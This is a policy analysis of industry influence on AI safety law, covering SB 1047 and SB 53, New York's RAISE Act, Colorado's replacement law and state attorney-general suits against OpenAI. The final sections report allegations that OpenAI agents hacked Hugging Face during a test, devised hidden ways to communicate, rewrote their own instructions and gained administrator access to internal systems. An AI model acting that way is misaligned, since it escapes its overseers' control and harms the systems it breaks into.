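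Officials can also have a financial interest in the policies they make. American law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but their superiors can waive the ban if they judge the interest too small to matter. David Sacks, who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received such waivers. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article's conclusions. The waivers show only that the White House, which had chosen him for the job, accepted his interests.

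Outside organizations also pay for some government staff. Several experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies paying for technical posts that the government could not fund itself. Advocates of AI safety have also funded staff. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

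These fellows gave Congress and federal agencies expertise they badly needed, and many of the fellows presumably would have held the same views without the money. Company-funded experts may be just as sincere. In both cases, the funder chooses which kind of expert an overworked legislator hears from first. The funding may not always have the effect the funder expects. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to adopt the most extreme regulations.

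The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door matters in AI policy. In early 2024, two thought it was not a major problem. Others expected it to become one after regulations took effect, because the staff who wrote the first rules would be valuable to companies. One expert compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had some connection to the industry.

### What businesses send to federal agencies

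The information capture that Wagner described could occur through the comments that American agencies take on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal requests for comment related to AI. They included only requests that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited, such as court cases, scientific articles and websites. Compared with comments the researchers had marked by hand, about 80% of what the model extracted was correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the real citations.

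Longer comments cite more sources, so the main comparison is between comments of equal length. The first column of numbers in the table applies the study's estimates to a comment of typical length. The other two columns show how many research articles and legal sources each group cited for every one that businesses cited.

| Who commented | Citations in a typical-length comment | Research articles, relative to businesses | Legal sources, relative to businesses |
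|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses supplied less documented evidence than every other kind of organization, and they mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. They also point out that companies often demand "evidence-based policymaking" while providing little evidence.

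This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm an agency with studies. It counts less against Wagner's own version, which concerns the total amount of material. The study compared comments of equal length, but length is part of what could overwhelm an agency. Businesses were also the largest group in the study, with 709 comments. An agency might therefore spend most of its time on comments from companies even if those comments had fewer citations per page.

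Information capture can also occur when an agency depends on a company for facts that only the company has. For example, a developer that describes its own unreleased model has no outside source to cite. Its comment would count as poor in evidence in this study, even though the agency might have to rely on it completely.

Trade associations cited legal and government sources much more often than individual businesses did, and many of them represent those businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case. If so, the row for businesses understates how much evidence the industry as a whole supplies.

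The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters do, as food companies have done in public health debates, but found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. An agency that wants to avoid depending on a few sources should therefore look at individual organizations, including those that advocate safety, and not only at whether a comment comes from industry.

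Counting how often agencies cite comments cannot show whether officials acted on them. Tran and colleagues could not test this, partly because many of the requests have not led to regulations. They cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a well-funded group's comment mainly to protect themselves in court. Tran and colleagues also cite research that found businesses do have disproportionate influence on final rules.

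### Counts of capture in news articles and interviews

The ten revolving-door cases are among 249 instances that Birhane and colleagues found in their 100 articles of mechanisms that can enable capture. Their list has 27 such mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings and retaliation against critics. Because of the way they chose the articles, the count doesn't show that capture is everywhere.

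The researchers used two groups of articles. The first 25 came from a collection that experts built during months of discussions about capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around international AI summits. The researchers chose these for relevance to AI regulation from articles whose titles contained words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "regulation". Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and revolving-door cases appeared in 24% and 5%. The measured frequency of each mechanism therefore depends heavily on how the articles are selected.

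Many of the mechanisms on the list also don't meet the narrower definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use, because they need not affect any policy. The list includes exaggerating what AI can do, complaining about unfair rules and breaking existing laws. A company that violates copyright law has not necessarily influenced any official. Labeling the articles was also difficult. Two people labeled each article separately, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences until they agreed.

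Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for and a record of how people justify industry-friendly policy. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

In 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named agenda-setting, meaning that companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider at all, as an important channel of influence. Experts named advocacy in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and information management, such as withholding details of how a model works, in 9.

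Agenda-setting can be hard to notice because an official may never see the alternatives. The experts' examples included the claim that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, and companies' preference for arguing about technical details they understand better than anyone in government. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Some experts thought Anthropic's safety policy could also set the agenda by making a company's own approach the starting point for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such influence isn't always harmful.

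The figure of 15 out of 17 is how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how often companies succeed with it. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most, so the experts may have named some they would not have thought of themselves. The researchers also found some of the experts through acquaintances, though they tried to include a range of political views. Estimating how common capture is would require taking a random sample from a full list of policy decisions and judging for each whether industry changed the outcome and whether the public lost by it, which neither study attempted.

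The interviews are also becoming dated. In early 2024, only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence, and another predicted that they would become one. Two and a half years later, the two largest AI networks had spent more than $110 million on a single election.

### What officials and voters say

Surveys of officials measure willingness more directly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. Many also said they felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. Such officials may sincerely support regulation but still depend on whoever offers to explain the technology to them.

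The officials risked nothing by giving these answers, and they gave them before super PACs began to spend heavily on AI. Local officials also seldom have power over frontier developers, and may worry more about surveillance and misinformation than about catastrophic risk. Regulators have said more about what persuades them. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If AI regulators feel the same way, safety advocates without money could still influence them with good evidence.

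Voters are the main counterweight to company money in the theories of Stigler and Peltzman. In 2026, two thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's super PACs. The statements by Lasher, Donalds and McAdams fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence because they come from only three politicians, who were saying popular things after an election.

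Much of the anger was about data centers rather than the safety of AI models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes AI's effect on key races mainly to opposition to data centers, which many people blame for higher electricity bills. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports exit polling in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision. But the question combined the two, so the result can't show how many of these voters cared about dangerous models.

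The difference matters because an official can satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about AI safety. In July 2026 Governor Hochul ordered a one-year halt to the construction of large data centers in New York. The order may protect residents from higher bills, but it does not require any developer to test a model or report an accident. Voters who worry about the chatbots their children use, or about AI-enabled hacking, which occurred several times in 2026, give officials a better reason to act on safety. That pressure could fade before the next election if there are fewer incidents over the next two years, while Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

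## How AI safety laws changed between draft and enactment

A legislator can weaken an AI safety bill to satisfy companies, then pass it to satisfy worried voters. Researchers can check whether this happened by comparing successive drafts, looking for who asked for each change, and judging whether the change helped the public, the companies or both. A change counts as capture, as defined earlier, only if industry caused it and it harmed the public.

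Summaries of these laws often get them wrong, so it is important to read the texts themselves. For example, a California safety bill still let the attorney general sue when it passed, although TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had persuaded the state to remove language about such lawsuits. The amendments limited most fines on developers to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

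### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, then a state senator, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophic harm. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It required developers, before training such a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

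Wiener had narrowed the bill at least twice by then. An earlier draft also covered any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations in 2024, however little computing power it used. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi blamed industry lobbying and false claims for this clause's removal. Without it, the bill would have covered fewer of the dangerous models over time, because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capabilities with less computing power. But the simpler rule made it easier for developers to know whether the bill applied to them.

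The amendments of August 15, 2024, are easier to trace to a company. According to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, Anthropic particularly objected to lawsuits before any harm had occurred and to a new Frontier Model Division that would police advanced models. Wiener removed the division and limited the fines. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and removed the penalty of perjury for false statements about compliance. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it. Six days after the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" (quoted in Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

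*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives reasons for each change. Calvin, who wrote it, worked for a group that supported the bill, so he had a motive to make the concessions look harmless, but several of his reasons are good. One amendment required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving firm assurances of safety. Courts already use that standard in ordinary injury cases, and it is hard to give firm assurances about a system that can behave unexpectedly. Another amendment let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training, which makes sense because testing often raises new questions. Wiener also made parts of the bill stricter. The amended bill required developers to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, and auditors could face penalties for knowingly writing misleading reports.

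The limit on fines is harder to defend. A developer that skipped the required precautions but caused no harm would usually have paid no fine. The attorney general could still ask a judge to intervene, but only if the developer's conduct threatened irreparable injury. The limit also reduced Anthropic's own legal exposure.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Both houses passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering how people used them. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, while large ones would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence, and he appointed a group of experts to advise on them.

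Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a law with a similar size threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it places its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill states that models from smaller companies may eventually need further legislation. It still relies on size thresholds, so Newsom's objection to them doesn't explain why he signed it. He may have cared more about how much a law demanded than about which models it covered. That would be defensible, because a badly drawn threshold does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure.

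### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener called the SB 53 text he released in July 2025 "a working draft" and invited comments, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) then proposed stricter terms, including outside audits from 2030. The table compares SB 1047 with this July version and with the law Newsom signed. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so stealing them amounts to stealing the model.

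| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 with the July amendments | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ calculations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Narrowed |
| Published safety plan | Required, and must meet a standard of reasonable care | Required; developer sets the standard | Required; developer sets the standard and must follow it | Kept but weakened |
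| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has it | No rule | Dropped |
| State oversight board | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | Dropped |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Mostly weakened |
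| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of catastrophe | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Weakened |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks | Weakened |
| Public report on each new model | No, only a statement to the attorney general | Yes | Yes, with less detail | Added |
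| Report on risks from a developer's internal use | No separate report | Public | Confidential summary to the state | Added |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training, then 30%; usually requires harm or imminent danger | Up to $10 million for the worst events | $1 million per violation; no harm required | Much lower, but easier to impose than under SB 1047 |

Most of the cuts between July and September happened quickly and partly in secret. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in private, took up SB 53 with 260 other bills and released a weaker version on August 29. Lawmakers made dozens more changes on September 5, and the Assembly passed the bill a week later. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which senators could consult before the final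 vote, still included a trade group's objection to a $100 million threshold that was no longer in the bill.

Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. When the newspaper asked who had wanted particular edits, his office said it was "unable to answer these questions". Emails between legislators, companies and the governor's staff might show who wanted them.

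### What the late changes did

The change on stolen weights is probably the hardest to justify. Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that someone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Under the law as signed, companies need not report such a theft to the state until someone has been hurt, when it may be too late to prevent more harm. Companies benefit because they can avoid reporting embarrassing security failures, but the public seems to gain little, except that a small office has fewer reports to read.

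Lawmakers also narrowed the rule on loss of control. The July version covered a loss of control that caused financial or property damage, while the law covers only one that causes death or bodily injury. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's models injured nobody in the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, so this rule would not require OpenAI to report it. Another rule might require a report, but only if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, did so outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so.

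At least one late change made the bill stricter for companies. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener in a hearing where the number 100 had come from, and the threshold in the final law is 50. This is one of the few edits that can be connected to a named legislator.

The lower fines are a large concession. SB 53 as signed allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to the San Francisco Public Press. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 allowed up to $100 million for a first violation. The $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to be fined. The Public Press calculates, misleadingly, that a $1 million fine for an event with 50 victims comes to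 $20,000 per life. The fine punishes failures such as hiding an incident or ignoring a published safety plan, one event can involve several violations, and victims can still sue under other laws. The attorney general can also seek these fines before anyone is harmed, which SB 1047 mostly ruled out.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) praises the law for strengthening the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. The law is an improvement on having no law, but lawmakers had narrowed the definition of such incidents less than four weeks before the signing. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) also praised the law's responsiveness, because the Department of Technology will recommend updates every year. The July version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer directly. Under the final law, the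 department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them, which gives companies another chance to lobby.

### New York's stricter bill

New York's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk, the RAISE Act, before Newsom signed SB 53. The New York bill banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and gave them 72 hours to report incidents. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 1047 would have allowed the same fines for a model that cost $100 million to train. The RAISE Act also required developers to report stolen weights before anyone was hurt, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, and let state officials read most of what companies blacked out of their safety plans.

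The legislature passed these terms, but they are a poor guide to the law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. A New York governor can negotiate substantial changes with the legislature when signing a bill, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted in 2025 that Governor Hochul might use this power to bring RAISE closer to SB 53. The final law kept the basic duty to have protocols against catastrophe, as ABC News reported in 2026. Advocates who relied on the legislature's votes alone would have overestimated how much of the bill would become law.

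### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 targeted harm to individuals, not catastrophes. It banned "algorithmic discrimination". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes this as AI output that might lead to decisions disfavoring people. The state delayed the law, and then xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

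The lawsuits may have worked even though nobody won them. No judge decided whether the original law was valid, so legislators elsewhere still can't tell whether a similar law would survive, and the federal government can make the same threat again. Federal attention to Colorado continued even after the state gave way and repealed its 2024 act. In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which laws like that act would be preempted where they conflicted with federal regulation.

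### The European code and the Omnibus

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues write that the code, which industry helped draft, became weaker at every stage until protections for human rights were optional. They make this point in passing and do not compare the drafts, so their claim is weak evidence about any particular change. It is even weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because drafters can make human rights protections optional and still require tests for dangerous capabilities.

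Birhane and colleagues also cite reports that the European Commission uncritically adopted industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it was fully in force. The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. A delay can be sensible if companies don't yet have the technical standards they need to comply. It also gives opponents more time to seek a repeal, and Colorado's law was replaced after a delay.

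### Weighing the explanations

The evidence that company pressure changed the bills is good for SB 1047 and weaker for SB 53. In 2024, Anthropic made specific requests and Wiener granted the main ones within weeks. In 2025, several late edits mainly helped companies, but the safety groups that sponsored the bill also took part in the discussions and may have traded some provisions for others. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law, but SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reporting, and only where a federal standard is at least about as strict.

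Some objections to the stronger drafts were technically sound, but they often justified smaller concessions than companies eventually got. Critics called the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 infeasible and a threat to open-source models, which anyone can copy and run. But by the time the bill passed, it required a shutdown only of models that the developer still controlled. The committee that proposed audits for SB 53 delayed the requirement until 2030 because there were too few AI auditors. The shortage doesn't explain why lawmakers then deleted the requirement, especially as Newsom's own experts had recommended outside assessments. Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement almost unanimously the following year.

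California's Department of Justice estimated that SB 53 would cost it about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, and said it could not absorb the cost. The final law sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Lawmakers may have made this change to save the department money or to use an office that already handled emergencies, and it did not necessarily weaken the law.

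Officials clearly worried about losing investment. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said SB 1047 had put California's position at "tremendous risk". Representative Zoe Lofgren had warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Moving a headquarters would not obviously help a company that still sold its models in the state, and withholding them would mean giving up a large market. California's $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026 shows that SB 53 did not drive investors away, but not whether the much stricter SB 1047 would have.

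Federal threats explain the changes to Colorado's law better than the changes to California's. When SB 53 was before the California Assembly, the US Senate had just voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on most state AI rules, and President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December, after Newsom had signed the bill. The lawsuits over Colorado's law came shortly before the state replaced it, so they probably added pressure, but the state had delayed the law before anyone sued. The threats also did not stop other states from introducing AI bills. A policy expert quoted by ABC News said legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more of them in 2026 than the year before.

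The California legislature had already passed Wiener's previous bill, the much stronger SB 1047, when it approved SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Winning a majority of legislators was therefore probably not the main obstacle to a stronger SB 53, though supporters of weakened bills often say that nothing stronger could have passed. Wiener also needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, and he had good reason to give up provisions that might provoke another veto. Some of the cuts may have been necessary for that, but neither Newsom nor Wiener has said which ones, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the weakening was needed to get the signature and how much only benefited the companies.

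## The record of state attorneys general

State attorneys general can sometimes use lawsuits or negotiation to get companies to do what legislatures have declined to require. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval, a request that went further than anything in the bill Newsom vetoed. Attorneys general were mostly writing letters to AI companies in August 2025, but by the end of November 2026, ten of them had sued OpenAI.

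### The OpenAI restructuring agreements

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganize so that investors could earn unlimited profits. Two attorneys general could have sued to stop it: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. They had a strong bargaining position. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on profits by early 2026. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could therefore have been very expensive.

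Jennings and Bonta used this position to raise concerns about ChatGPT's safety as well as the protection of charitable assets. They met with OpenAI and then wrote to its board, citing reports that linked chatbots to recent suicides. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* quotes their demand that the company "amplify safety" while the two offices reviewed its plan.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's restructuring plan on similar conditions. The nonprofit keeps control of the new company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and both attorneys general receive notice of major governance changes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced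 OpenAI's promise to stay in the state as one of the concessions he had won.

These conditions gave the public a safeguard, the power to halt a release, that no American statute required at the time. California's SB 53 does not give anyone that power. The conditions' main weakness is that they rely on OpenAI's own directors to use it. When the deal closed, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control.

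Critics wanted a more independent nonprofit. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to reopen the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition argued that the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission or its billions of dollars in charitable assets. It cited new evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk owns a rival developer and had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI, but that doesn't make the evidence false.

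Neither attorney general is publicly known to have enforced the conditions in court. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the company, but he based it on other laws. The conditions may also have targeted the wrong stage of a model's development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so a power to halt releases would not obviously have prevented the attack.

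### A task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

In November 2025, two weeks after the restructuring, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, a Democrat and a Republican, started an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2025), the task force aims to identify emerging risks to the public, write safety guidelines for developers, and follow new developments in AI.

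Attorneys general have reasonable grounds for working with the companies. Few of them employ people who understand how developers train and test models, and a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to find out. Guidelines that both parties support could also survive a change of attorney general more easily than one office's policy.

However, the arrangement gives two regulated companies a say in what the officials regard as a risk. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues considered this kind of influence, called agenda-setting, important. If OpenAI follows a guideline that it helped write and somebody is later hurt, it could also cite the guideline in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. An attorney general who had approved the guideline would find it awkward to argue otherwise. North Carolina and Utah had both signed the August 2025 letter warning 12 companies about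 chatbots and children, and the recipients included OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the California Attorney General's list.

The task force is not publicly known to have produced any guidelines by December 2026. North Carolina and Utah had not joined the states suing OpenAI by the end of November, but this is very weak evidence that cooperation had made them more lenient. If the ten states that sued had been chosen at random from the 50, there would still have been a 64% chance that neither was among them. A guideline that OpenAI or Microsoft had opposed would be better evidence that the task force is independent.

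### Letters and subpoenas

In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress about a proposal to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill. In *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), the California Attorney General's office stressed the danger to children and the need for states to use existing laws as well as write new ones. The signers were also defending the powers of their own offices, so the letter is better evidence that they want to keep those powers than of how they would use them.

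In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. The letter cited at least six deaths and demanded better safeguards and more testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. It went to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and also to Anthropic, the large developer most in favor of regulation. The letter was entirely about harm to users, and ConsumerAffairs' account doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

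Signing such a letter is a poor predictor of whether an attorney general will sue. California's list of signatories to the August 2025 letter includes 42 states, eight of which (19%) had sued OpenAI by the end of November 2026. Two of the eight states not on the list (25%), Kansas and Montana, had also sued. These numbers are too small to show that states that did not sign were more willing to sue, but they are not evidence that those states were less willing.

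A subpoena puts more pressure on a company than a letter because it can force the company to hand over documents. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that 42 attorneys general had formed a coalition and that New York's had served OpenAI with a subpoena. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that summarized the story, found no official confirmation of the coalition's size or the subpoena's scope. The December letter also came from 42 attorneys general, but the two groups may not have had the same members. OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before the reported date of the subpoena. An investigation is especially unwelcome then because a company must disclose serious legal risks to prospective investors.

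### Florida's suit

On June 1, 2026, James Uthmeier of Florida became the first attorney general to sue OpenAI. He also sued Altman personally. The complaint's ten counts include unfair business practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Most of the allegations concern individual users: people whom ChatGPT encouraged to kill themselves or others, teenagers who became addicted to it, and children under 13 whose data OpenAI collected without their parents' consent. Uthmeier wants damages, court orders against these practices, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

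Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's office had earlier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The investigation was still open in June, according to the office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI has said ChatGPT was not responsible for the shooting.

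The complaint uses product law to raise catastrophic risk. Under one test for defective design, a product is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Uthmeier argues that ChatGPT's dangers include human extinction, since Altman and OpenAI have said so themselves. In the next paragraph, he turns to self-harm and violence, which he calls more immediate dangers. This is a clever way to bring catastrophic risk before a judge, but the case doesn't depend on the extinction argument. A jury could find ChatGPT defective because of deaths that have already occurred, without deciding whether AI could cause extinction.

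The defendants moved the case to federal court, where they would probably have had a better chance of arguing that federal law overrides Florida law. Uthmeier had prepared for this by stating in the complaint that he was making no federal claims. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge decided only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue that federal law blocks some of the claims.

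On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ends. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six things he wants the court to forbid. Five are consumer issues, such as offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting its safety, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The sixth is the development of any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party.

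That last request would give Florida something close to a licensing system for OpenAI, without a statute defining who the third party is, who pays it or what standard it applies. The Gujarat trial showed that those details matter. OpenAI will presumably also object that a county-level court in Florida should not control research in California. Three days before the motion, the company announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models, so a judge could reasonably ask why an urgent order was necessary. Uthmeier could reply that OpenAI can end a voluntary pause at any time.

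Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), lists both the suit and the motion as still under deliberation. No ruling on either was publicly known in December 2026.

### Eight states on one day

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the allegations about users resemble Florida's and include claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia.

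These complaints contain much more than Florida's original one about AI systems that escape human control, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack after Florida filed. Kansas's complaint, as quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, describes agents that hacked into companies, invented hidden ways to communicate and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

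The states also want orders that reach beyond consumer products. They ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), citing Reuters. Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. That request could backfire, because developers discover that a model is dangerous by testing it. A court could avoid this by prohibiting only tests in insecure environments.

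The eight suits against OpenAI are not independent judgments about the company. Iowa's complaint accuses it of addicting minors to "a tool that feigns human compassion to collect their data with no parental oversight", the same words Florida's complaint used four months earlier. Sharing text is sensible for small offices and may have made some of these suits possible. But a flaw in the shared argument could defeat several suits, as could a single federal statute. The separate courts offer some protection, since a judge in Idaho does not have to follow a judge in Iowa.

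OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, so some of the allegations may describe a product that has since changed. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He had subpoenaed the company in September or October (accounts differ). His complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI models had accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents had gained administrator-level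 access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

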